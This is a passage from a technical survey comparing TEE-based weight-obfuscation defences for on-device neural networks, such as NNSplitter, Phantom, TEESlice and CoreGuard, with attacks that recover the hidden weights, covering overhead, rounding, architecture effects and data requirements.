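Data transfer and recovery account for 84% to 92% of the time needed to run one block. The graphics processor accounts for less than 1%, although its speed is the reason for releasing the weights. BERT-Base has twelve such blocks, so a full pass would take 10 to 11 seconds.

A commercial version should be much faster, because Zhou and colleagues wrote their prototype in Python and passed data between the TEE and the graphics processor through sockets, a slow channel meant for communication between separate programs. The table also has no row for a block that runs entirely in the TEE, so readers cannot tell from it how much time obfuscation saves.

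Moon and colleagues' measurements on an Arm chip are consistent with this. Their simulated ShadowNet took 4.33 times as long as ASGARD. When they removed the obfuscation but still moved data in and out of the TEE, it took 1.43 times as long as ASGARD. Disguising and recovering the data therefore took about two thirds of ShadowNet's time. The comparison favours ShadowNet because it leaves out the overhead of the communication channel, which ShadowNet uses more often than ASGARD does.

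TEESlice probably adds about as much overhead as obfuscation when it protects a LoRA model. The TEE does the same arithmetic for an adapter as for a mask of the same rank, and data enters and leaves the TEE at the same points. A defender who chose a low-rank mask over a private adapter would therefore gain little speed and would give the attacker something to analyse.

### When obfuscation is worth the added risk

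If the private model comes from a public checkpoint and the owner controls the training, keeping adapters in the TEE is usually better than obfuscation. The strongest attacks on obfuscation rely on that checkpoint, whereas TEESlice can release it safely. Obfuscation may still make sense if adapters are less accurate than full fine-tuning on a particular task, although Li and colleagues did not see this problem in their tests.

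If the device can give a protected virtual machine its own accelerator, isolating the whole model adds a few percent of overhead and needs no special training. Developers who ship to many kinds of phone can't yet rely on this support.

Obfuscation makes the most sense for a large model that its owner trained from scratch, running on a device whose TEE is small and cannot use the accelerator. Such a model has no public part, so the attacker has no checkpoint to compare it with. CoreGuard suits this situation, and it keeps transfer overhead low by moving data in and out of the TEE only a few times.

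Obfuscation also has an advantage over a protected virtual machine with unencrypted memory when an attacker can read the phone's memory chips. The attacker could read the whole model from the virtual machine's memory. Obfuscation is designed for an attacker who already sees everything outside the TEE, so reading the chips exposes the disguised weights no further. This advantage depends on the TEE encrypting its own memory, which holds the secrets that undo the disguise.

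The two approaches also differ in what the owner can do after a failure. A vendor can fix a flaw in a hypervisor with an update, which protects any model that attackers haven't copied yet. Disguised weights are already on every device, so an attacker can save a copy and use any attack that researchers publish later.

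## How results differ between convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models

Researchers have tested obfuscation on networks as different as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and Qwen2.5, a family of language models from 2024. The choice of network affects how much overhead a scheme adds, how well an attack works and how much the defender could lose.

Protection can make a model's answers slightly worse even when the secret is present, which lowers authorised accuracy, or it can increase running time and memory use. Raising the rank of a low-rank mask, for example, increases computation in the TEE but does not change the authorised answers. A scheme that retrains the network can run quickly but lose accuracy.

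### Rounding and low-precision weights

Masks, scalings and permutations cancel exactly in algebra, so any loss of accuracy comes from rounding, because computers keep a limited number of digits. Permuting columns causes no rounding errors because it only moves numbers, but scaling and then dividing usually causes tiny ones.

Larger masks cause larger rounding errors. Half-precision numbers, a common format for saving memory, are 0.5 apart between 512 and 1,024. If the correct output is 1.3 and the mask adds 1,000, the graphics processor rounds 1,001.3 to 1,001.5, and the TEE gets 1.5 after subtracting the mask. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the spacing in that range is about 0.00006, so the error hardly matters.

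Masking can destroy much of the detail in weights stored at low precision. If a layer's weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, an 8-bit format can store them in steps of about 0.0008. If a mask widens the range to between −10 and 10, the steps grow to about 0.08, and most of the detail in the private weights is lost before the TEE can subtract the mask. The defender would have to store the masked weights in a larger format, and going from 8 to 16 bits adds 8 gigabytes for a language model with 8 billion weights. Permuting the weights avoids this problem. Li and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the original models and those protected with CoreGuard, which uses permutation.

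One-time pads also add large random numbers to the data. In Phantom, Bai and colleagues avoid the rounding problem by using whole numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime. Suppose the prime is 17, the input is 5, the weight is 3 and the pad is 15. The TEE adds the pad to the input to get 20 and sends the remainder, 3. The graphics processor multiplies this by the weight and returns 9. The TEE then subtracts the weight times the pad, 45, to get −36, which leaves a remainder of 15, the correct value of 5 × 3.

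The remainders lose no information, but Phantom loses some earlier, when it converts the data to 8-bit numbers. Bai and colleagues do not report the effect of this conversion separately. In their results, Phantom and NNSplitter have the same authorised accuracy, to two decimal places, for all nine combinations of network and dataset. This suggests that Bai and colleagues listed the accuracy of the unprotected models instead of measuring each protected one.

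Zhou, Luo and colleagues measured two small accuracy losses for NNSplitter, both on CIFAR-100. ResNet-20 and MobileNet-v2 each classified one fewer of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. Using one value for all the restored weights made each differ from its original value by at most 0.0006 in ResNet-20 and 0.0003 in MobileNet-v2.

### Accuracy after retraining

Retraining can raise or lower accuracy by much more. TEESlice keeps a public network fixed and trains small private pieces around it. The next table, based on Bai and colleagues' results, gives each TEESlice model's accuracy minus that of the ordinary fine-tuned model, in percentage points.

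| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | +2.24 | +5.87 | −2.20 |
| ResNet-18 | +0.64 | +4.04 | −8.57 |
| VGG-16 | +0.04 | +0.35 | −5.13 |

TEESlice lost only 0.3 points on average, which fits its designers' finding that it made no difference overall. But it did better in all six CIFAR tests and worse in all three STL-10 tests, so the dataset seems to matter more than the network. The two kinds of model were also trained differently, which could explain some of the differences.

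Some of the numbers in the ResNet-18 and VGG-16 rows may be copying errors, because two such different networks are unlikely to match this closely. The ordinary models' accuracies differ by exactly 0.01 points on all three datasets. With Phantom applied and no key, the two networks have identical accuracies in all six tests.

### What the architecture allows

Multiplying the input of ReLU, the usual activation function in convolutional networks, by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. This isn't true of GELU, which many transformers use instead. Doubling GELU's input from 1 to 2 more than doubles its output, from 0.84 to 1.95. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, doesn't preserve scaling either. Doubling the scores (1, 0) to (2, 0) changes the proportions from 73% and 27% to 88% and 12%.

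Layer normalisation, another standard part of a transformer, subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the whole list leaves the result unchanged, so a later layer that halved the result to compensate would introduce an error. Doubling one number can change every number in the result. For example, doubling the first number in (1, 2, 6) changes the result from (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) to (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41).

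Reordering is easier to carry through a transformer. GELU handles each number separately, and normalisation uses the average and spread of a list, which do not depend on its order, so the defender only has to put the normalisation layer's own weights in the same order. This helps explain why TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard, both designed for transformers, use permutations. ArrowCloak does scale transformer weights, but the TEE must remove the scaling before each GELU or normalisation step, so data enters the TEE much more often than with CoreGuard.

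Residual connections limit how freely a defender can reorder a layer's output values, because they add the layer's input to its output. If the input is (1, 2) and the output is (10, 20), the sum is (11, 22). If the layer's weights swap its output to (20, 10), the sum becomes (21, 12), which is not a reordering of (11, 22). Swapping the input as well gives (22, 11), the correct numbers in the new order.

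Residual connections run through a whole transformer, so its blocks have to share one feature order unless the TEE changes it between blocks. CoreGuard relies on this shared order, so an attacker who works it out from one matrix knows it for every locked layer. ResNets also have residual connections. AlexNet and VGG do not, so each of their layers could have its own order.

Matrix size also matters. In the first layer of a typical convolutional network, a filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colour channels, so it has only 27 weights. A matrix column has at least 768 weights in BERT-Base or ViT-Base, and at least 1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

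Removing a low-rank mask adds proportionally less arithmetic when the weight matrix is wide. For a first convolutional layer with 64 filters of 27 entries each, removing a rank-8 mask takes 42% as much arithmetic as the layer itself. The share falls to 2.1% for a 768 × 768 matrix and 1.0% for a 1,536 × 1,536 one. But long columns are easier for an attacker to tell apart, because two random columns with n entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n, which is 0.19 for 27 entries, 0.04 for 768 and 0.03 for 1,536.

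### Results on convolutional networks

In the NNSplitter study, the smaller networks were more easily damaged. The next table groups Zhou, Luo and colleagues' results by network. The third column shows how much accuracy fell when they altered the same number of weights at random. The last column shows how many more weights they had to alter when they picked the filters at random instead of using the trained controller.

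| Network | Share of weights altered | Accuracy lost with random weights | Extra weights without the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 (3 datasets) | 0.001–0.008% | 0.8–6.2 points | 41–53% |
| ResNet-18 (2 datasets) | 0.002% | 1.7 points | 81–82% |
| MobileNet-v2 (3 datasets) | 0.015–0.037% | 7.6–23.4 points | 26–90% |
| ResNet-20 (1 dataset) | 0.034% | 11.9 points | 125% |

MobileNet-v2 has about 2 million weights and this ResNet-20 has only 280,000, while the other two networks have 10 to 28 million. Small networks probably have fewer spare weights to make up for damaged ones. However, NNSplitter also altered a larger share of the weights in MobileNet-v2 and ResNet-20, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

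The controller made the most consistent difference in the ResNets, possibly because residual connections carry undamaged data around a damaged layer, so choosing the right filters matters more. This explanation is a guess, since there are only three ResNet results.

In Bai and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks on NNSplitter, AlexNet was the only network that failed to recover at the higher learning rate. On all three datasets, it scored almost exactly the same as a network that gives every picture the same answer. It recovered at the lower rate, so the higher rate probably caused training to fail.

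Phantom's results on AlexNet are also suspiciously regular. After fine-tuning, every version scored exactly 10.00% on CIFAR-10 and 1.00% on CIFAR-100, at both learning rates. The attacker came closest to succeeding against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with every layer protected, reaching 32.83%, compared with 37.33% for the same network trained from random weights. With only three layers protected, the attacker reached 1.43%, so protecting more layers did not always help.

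The Phantom and NNSplitter studies did not test transformers. Phantom would need some changes because it evaluates possible designs by which neurons produce an output above zero. This test suits ReLU, but GELU also lets small negative values through. NNSplitter should transfer more easily because it already treats each output of an ordinary matrix layer as a filter. Its kind of mask also disabled the four transformers that Zhou, Li and colleagues tested, although their attack, Collapse, then repaired them.

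### Results on ViT, BERT and GPT-2

ArrowRevelio, the attack on ArrowCloak, worked about equally well on vision and language models. Liu and colleagues measured a median error in its estimate of the shared mask direction of 0.016 degrees for ViT-Base and BERT-Base and 0.015 degrees for GPT-2. The errors were nearly the same even though the scaled columns in a typical GPT-2 layer had about 33 times the average squared length of those in ViT-Base. All three models are 768 wide, so this comparison does not test the prediction that wider models are easier to attack.

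The attack matched every column correctly in BERT-Base and GPT-2 but missed a few in ViT. The cause seems to lie in ViT's public weights, perhaps in a few columns that are hard to tell apart, because the attack also missed a few in the artificial ViT, which had random changes instead of fine-tuning. Heavier fine-tuning seems a less likely cause. Liu and colleagues trained the ViT classifier with an initial learning rate 50 times BERT's, but they trained the main part of the ViT segmentation model at a rate close to BERT's, and the attack matched slightly fewer of the segmentation model's columns than the classifier's.

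These mismatches may help explain why the recovered ViT classifier agreed with the private one less often than the recovered language models agreed with theirs. The task also matters because ViT had 100 classes to choose from and the language models had two, which gave small errors in ViT's weights more chances to change the answer.

### How much there is to protect

A defence can at most remove the accuracy that an attacker gains from the private weights, which is the white-box bound minus the black-box reference. If an attacker gets 90% accuracy with exposed weights and 70% with the public checkpoint, perfect protection lowers the attacker's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

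The next table shows the room, calculated from Zhou, Li and colleagues' results. In QNLI, a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The last column gives the accuracy of the surrogate that Collapse built when the defender combined a sparse mask, a low-rank mask, scaling and permutation.

| Model and task | White-box bound | Black-box reference | Room for protection | Recovered surrogate |
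|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 90.44% | 68.44% | 22.00 points | 90.62% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 84.67% | 45.80% | 38.87 points | 83.69% |
| BERT-Base, QNLI | 90.43% | 63.48% | 26.95 points | 89.97% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 93.16% | 58.20% | 34.96 points | 93.36% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 84.38% | 66.41% | 17.97 points | 83.40% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, QNLI | 91.99% | 62.11% | 29.88 points | 89.84% |
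| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 94.14% | 51.17% | 42.97 points | 92.38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 91.41% | 72.36% | 19.05 points | 89.28% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, QNLI | 93.75% | 67.58% | 26.17 points | 92.26% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 96.68% | 69.53% | 27.15 points | 94.86% |

Averaged over the three text tasks, the room for protection is 33.6 points for BERT-Base, 30.3 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 24.1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. There may therefore be less to protect in larger models, because a better public checkpoint gives the attacker a better start.

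However, the evidence for this trend is weak. Most of the difference between the two Qwen models comes from the smaller one's unusually low black-box reference on SST-2. If that reference had matched the larger model's 69.53%, the smaller model's average room would have been 24.2 points, almost the same as the larger one's. On MNLI, the larger model had slightly more room.

Each setting was run only once, so the results also do not show how much the black-box reference would vary with repeated training. The test sets also seem to have been small. All 18 bounds and references for the text tasks are rounded multiples of 1/1,024, which suggests that the tests used 512 or 1,024 examples. With 512 examples, a score near 60% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

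An attacker given 1% of the training set has about 3,900 examples for MNLI but only 670 for SST-2. This may partly explain why the SST-2 references were so low.

Wang and colleagues' ArrowMatch experiments give a different ranking. The room was 48.7 points for ViT-Base on CIFAR-100 and 27.4 for BERT-Base on MNLI, compared with 22.0 and 38.9 in Zhou, Li and colleagues' results. The attacker had about 1% of the training data or less in both studies, so other details of the training must matter a great deal. Because the room depends on the whole experiment, neither study shows that vision transformers in general have more or less to protect than language models.

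For convolutional networks, Bai and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of the accuracy gap between private models and fine-tuned public ones. They fine-tuned TEESlice's public backbones on 10% of the training data and reached an average accuracy of 79.2%, 3.4 points below the private models. The gap was 8.5 points for ResNet-18 and 2.3 for VGG-16. For AlexNet, the fine-tuned public model was slightly more accurate than the private one.

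This estimate assumes the backbones had no earlier training on the task. That is doubtful, because Bai and colleagues elsewhere list 95.47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the ResNet-18 backbone, which a network trained only on ImageNet could not reach. If the estimate is even roughly right, an attacker with that much data would have little reason to steal these models.

### Larger models and text generation

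Collapse did slightly worse on the Qwen models than on BERT-Base, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Against the four combined operations, its surrogates achieved an average of 99% of the possible gain for BERT-Base, 95% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 92% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In every case, the surrogates were within about two points of the white-box bound. Zhou, Li and colleagues checked the accuracy of each stage of the attack only on BERT-Base.

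The proposed defence, which blends columns and rows, also shows no steady trend with model size. The surrogates averaged 8.3 points above the black-box reference for Qwen2.5-0.5B but 1.1 points below it for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For BERT-Base they averaged 4.1 points below, although the results leave out QNLI.

Larger matrices would slow the attacks, but not enough to prevent them. ArrowRevelio's running time grows at most with the cube of the matrix width. It took 11.5 seconds on BERT-Base, so by a rough calculation it would take about two hours on a model the size of LLaMA3-8B.

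The main studies of these attacks did not test models that large. The largest model in the Collapse experiments has 1.54 billion weights, and the largest in ArrowMatch's main experiments, GPT2-XL, has about the same number. The language tasks were also classification. Liu and colleagues attacked GPT-2, which can generate text, but only after fine-tuning it to classify sentences as positive or negative.

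Neither the CoreGuard study nor Saini and colleagues' attack shows how well an attacker could match disguised columns to a public checkpoint with 8 billion weights. Both cover text-generation models of that size, but CoreGuard's attacker did not have the public weights, and Saini and colleagues exploited reused noise.

Generating text may be a harder test for a surrogate than classification because each word depends on the ones before it. The recovered GPT-2 classifier agreed with the private model on 97.94% of whole sentences. If a surrogate agreed on the same share of individual tokens and its errors were independent, it would produce an identical 100-token answer only about 12% of the time. Many of the other answers could be just as good, so the defender would need to compare quality as well as wording.

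Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect in image generators, which produce a picture over many steps. They compared pictures from the private and recovered models using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that gives identical pictures a score of 1. Pictures from the emoji model scored 0.85 and those from the jewellery model 0.61, even though the attack had matched 100.00% of the columns in both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that small errors in the recovered weights may build up from step to step.

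A more informative experiment would fine-tune a public model with at least 8 billion weights for mathematics or programming, obfuscate it and attack it with Collapse or ArrowRevelio. It could then compare the surrogate's answers with those of the private model and the original public model. If the public model already solved most of the problems, even a perfect copy of the private weights would gain the attacker little.

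## When the defender has little training data

The company that obfuscates a model may not be the one that trained it. A phone maker might license a model from another firm. An app store could also obfuscate the model, since Zhang and colleagues designed VeilNN to create a separate variant for each user when the model is distributed. Even the firm that trained the model may not have the data, because a contract required it to delete the records or a hospital never let them leave its own computers.

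The sizes of three datasets matter here, and they can differ widely: the original model's training data, the defender's auxiliary data and the attacker's task data. For example, a licensed model may have learned from 50,000 pictures, while the firm protecting it has 500 and the attacker has 5,000.

### What each scheme needs data for

Huang and colleagues' survey divides obfuscation schemes into those that work in software and those that rely on hardware. Each group includes some schemes that need data and some that do not.

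| Scheme | What the defender uses data for |
|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator, TransLinkGuard, Soter, LoRO, ArrowCloak, ConvShatter, Amulet | Nothing |
| Magnitude | Nothing, because it picks weights by size |
| NNSplitter | Finding harmful values, comparing filters, checking the restored network |
| Phantom | Ranking layers, comparing designs, training the added layers |
| TSQP | Training the model to resemble its public checkpoint less |
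| TEESlice | Training and pruning the private slices |
| AegisGuard | Training the adapters and ranking them |

Permutations, scalings and random masks need no training examples, because the defender only draws random numbers and applies them to the weights. Zheng and colleagues' algorithm for ConvShatter, for instance, takes only the weights and the numbers of shared and decoy kernels as input.

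A defender can check without labelled data whether obfuscation has preserved a model's outputs, by comparing the obfuscated model with the original on any inputs. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues did this for ModelObfuscator with random inputs. Mao and colleagues found that Amulet changed the final outputs of small image networks by only about 0.0001. VeilNN is harder to check because its variants give different answers, so an app store would want labelled examples to check that each variant was still accurate.

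Zhou, Luo and colleagues describe NNSplitter as "training-free", meaning it works on a finished model. They tested it on pretrained networks they had downloaded. But NNSplitter still needs labelled pictures, both to damage the weights and to score the controller's choices.

The defender must also choose ε, which sets how far an eligible weight may lie from the constant c that later replaces it. If ε is too large, accuracy falls for authorised users. The best setting is hard to guess, since the values in the study ranged from 0.00003 to 0.004. A defender who could not test ε could store every original weight instead of the single constant, which would nearly double the storage needed in the TEE but restore the network exactly.

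In Phantom, Bai and colleagues rank the network's layers by simulating an attack, fine-tuning test versions of the network on 10% of the training set. A defender who has only 1% cannot run this simulation. Comparing designs for the added layers takes less data, because the score used to compare them needs only a small batch of unlabelled inputs.

Low-precision models raise a smaller problem. The defender can convert weights to integers without any data, because the range of the weights is known. The values that pass between layers depend on the input, so a defender who converts them too usually records their range by running sample inputs through the network. These samples don't need labels. TSQP's extra training is more demanding, and Mao and colleagues note that TSQP slightly lowers accuracy.

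TEESlice needs data to train its private slices and to decide how many to keep. Li and colleagues remove slices only while accuracy stays above 99% of the ordinary model's.

A defender who already has a fully fine-tuned model W and its public checkpoint P might be able to skip the training. The defender could subtract P from W, use SVD to approximate the difference with a low-rank matrix, keep that matrix in the TEE and release only P. The accuracy loss would depend on how much of the fine-tuning the low-rank matrix captures.

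### Missing experiments, and one indirect clue

Neither the NNSplitter study nor the Phantom study varied the defender's share of the training data. There are therefore no measurements for either scheme, on any architecture, of authorised accuracy, unauthorised accuracy or resistance to fine-tuning when the defender has 1%, 5% or 10% of that data.

In Bai and colleagues' results, TEESlice lost accuracy only on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training pictures, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The small training set might explain the loss if the slices need a lot of data.

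The clue disappears when the baseline is the ordinary STL-10 models that Li and colleagues trained. Compared with those, the same TEESlice models are 3.6 points more accurate for AlexNet, 1.2 points less accurate for ResNet-18 and 0.4 points less accurate for VGG-16. So 5,000 labelled pictures seem to have been enough. But STL-10 is an easy case, because its labelled pictures come from ImageNet, which is also the usual training set for public image models. A medical or industrial task might need more.

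### What a small sample can tell

The figures in this section are rough estimates, calculated from sampling theory, of what a defender could do with less data. They are not experimental results.

If a model's true accuracy is p, the accuracy measured on N randomly chosen examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). The next table applies this formula to different shares of the 50,000 CIFAR training images. The last column is for a defender who tries 200 ways of damaging a network, each of which leaves it with a true accuracy of 20%, and picks the one with the lowest measured accuracy.

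| Labelled pictures | Share of training set | Standard error at 10% accuracy | Standard error at 93% accuracy | Expected lowest score of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 1.3 points | 1.1 points | 15.1% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 0.6 points | 0.5 points | 17.8% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points | 18.4% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 0.13 points | 0.11 points | 19.5% |

Checking one obfuscated model is easy. If it scores 10% on 500 pictures, the defender can be confident that its true accuracy is below 20%.

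Choosing the best of many candidates is less reliable, because the winner's low score is partly luck. In the first row, the defender would expect about 15% accuracy from a network that really has 20%. The calculation treats the 200 errors as independent, but the defender would score every candidate on the same pictures, so the errors would be partly correlated and the bias would be smaller. A separate set of pictures, kept back for the final check, would reveal this bias.

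This bias matters little for NNSplitter, whose chosen changes lower accuracy by about 80 percentage points on ten-class tasks. Zhou, Luo and colleagues seem to have scored candidates on the same test images they used to report the final accuracy, although they call these images validation data in one passage. With 10,000 images, the bias in their results would have been tiny.

The altered weights could also overfit, so that they make the network misclassify the defender's pictures but not others. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, NNSplitter changed 782 weights, so a defender with 500 pictures would be adjusting more weights than they had pictures.

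The published results suggest this is unlikely. Five of the nine damaged networks scored exactly 10.00% on a ten-class task or 1.00% on CIFAR-100. A network gets these scores if it puts every picture in the same class, because each test set has the same number of pictures per class. Damage that severe probably does not depend on the details of particular pictures, so changes found with a small sample should also work on new pictures.

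Small differences are much harder to measure. Suppose an ordinary model has 80% accuracy, so TEESlice is allowed to lose up to 0.8 points while removing slices. With 500 pictures, the standard error of each accuracy measurement is 1.8 points. Testing both models on the same pictures helps, but if one model is right and the other wrong on 5% of the pictures, the difference still has a standard error of about 1 point. TEESlice repeats this check after every round of pruning, so it could eventually accept a model that passed by luck.

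Phantom's ranking of layers has the same problem, and the fine-tuning in each test makes it worse. When Zhou, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned damaged networks on random samples of the training data, the results varied with the sample. With 500 pictures, a defender could probably tell a very good position for an added layer from a very bad one, but probably couldn't rank positions with close scores.

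### Using other data instead

A defender who lacks labels can use the working model to label any picture. If the model is 93% accurate, most of those labels will be right. The wrong ones do little harm when the defender is trying to damage a network, because the aim is to make the obfuscated network disagree with the original. The defender therefore mainly needs suitable inputs, which could be similar public pictures or synthetic ones.

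Nayak and Khatri (2022) tested synthetic data for a related purpose in *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*. They assumed that a model's owner would withhold the training data as proprietary or sensitive and let others only query the model. They made synthetic images with a generative model and used model-stealing methods to train a copy of the protected model. They then used this copy to train a network that repairs images after a filter has removed adversarial noise.

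On CIFAR-10, this defence raised accuracy under a strong adversarial attack by 38.98% or 32.01%, depending on which network the attacker used to design the inputs. Synthetic pictures can therefore support a demanding defence even without access to the weights. An obfuscating defender has the weights, which should make the task easier. However, Nayak and Khatri aimed to keep a model accurate, and their results do not show how well damage optimised on synthetic pictures would resist fine-tuning.

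A defender could also make a cruder change that needs no data. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tried one on VGG-11 for comparison with NNSplitter, setting every scale in the normalisation layers to 1 and every added constant to 0.

| Change to VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 | Data needed | Numbers altered | Accuracy after the change | After fine-tuning on 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset normalisation layers | None | 5,504 | 13.77% | 59.15% |
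| NNSplitter | Training and test pictures | 876 | 10.78% | 48.75% |

The simple reset did nearly as much initial damage. It requires the TEE to store about six times as many numbers, but at four bytes each they take up only 22 kilobytes. The attacker recovered about 10 points less accuracy against NNSplitter than against the reset. That advantage may not last, because Bai and colleagues restored most NNSplitter models almost completely with a better learning rate. An attacker with the public checkpoint could also copy its normalisation values into the reset layers.

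A drawback of public data is that the attacker can get it too. If a defender ranked layers for Phantom using a public dataset, an attacker could run the same ranking on the public checkpoint, guess where the added layers are, and have far fewer arrangements to test. Secrets drawn at random, such as permutations, do not have this weakness.

### How much data the attacker has

More task data helps an attacker repair stolen weights, but it also reduces the attacker's need to steal them. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested how much data helps with repair by fine-tuning damaged VGG-11 networks on between 1% and 10% of the training data, with five runs at each percentage. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of data on all three datasets.

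Two other studies give an idea of the second effect because they cover the same nine combinations of convolutional network and dataset. The private models average about 82% accuracy in both. Li and colleagues' black-box attacker, with less than 1% as many labeled examples as the training set, averaged 16.9%. Bai and colleagues' networks trained from random weights on 10% of the data averaged 51.3%.

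The most a defence could take away from the attacker therefore fell from about 65 points to 31, even though the second attacker started without a public model. The studies also differed in other ways, so the amount of data does not account for all of the change.

The starting model can matter as much as the data. With 1% of CIFAR-100, Zhou, Li and colleagues reached 68.44% accuracy by fine-tuning a public ViT-Base. Li and colleagues' five convolutional networks reached only 10.5% to 17.2% with a similar number of examples. An attacker limited to 1% of the data can therefore be weak against one architecture and fairly strong against another.

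Zheng and colleagues, who allow the attacker up to 10% of the training data, report results as multiples of the black-box reference. The attacker reached 2.60 times the reference with unprotected models, 2.44 with Magnitude, 2.25 with Soter, 1.95 with ShadowNet and 1.14 with GroupCover. The figure for ConvShatter was 0.56, and it stayed below 1 on CIFAR-100 as the number of queries rose from 500 to 30,000. In practice, a defense with a result below the reference protects no better than one that matches it.

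If the attacker has as much data as the defender, the benefit of hiding the model depends on where its value came from. Suppose an owner trained TEESlice's private slices on 500 pictures. An attacker with 500 similar pictures could download the same backbone and train equally good slices, so hiding the originals would achieve little. Bai and colleagues justify their 10% limit with a similar argument, that an attacker with more data could build a comparable model from a standard architecture.

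The licensed model, by contrast, learned from 50,000 pictures that neither side has, so the attacker still has a strong reason to steal it. The attacker can also measure repairs as precisely as the defender measured the damage. With 500 pictures, a rise in accuracy from 10% to 20% is clearly larger than sampling error, so the attacker can try one repair after another and keep those that work.

An attacker may not need any data to attack a scheme that requires none from the defender. ArrowRevelio, for example, makes no queries to the device, so limiting the number of queries would not have stopped it.
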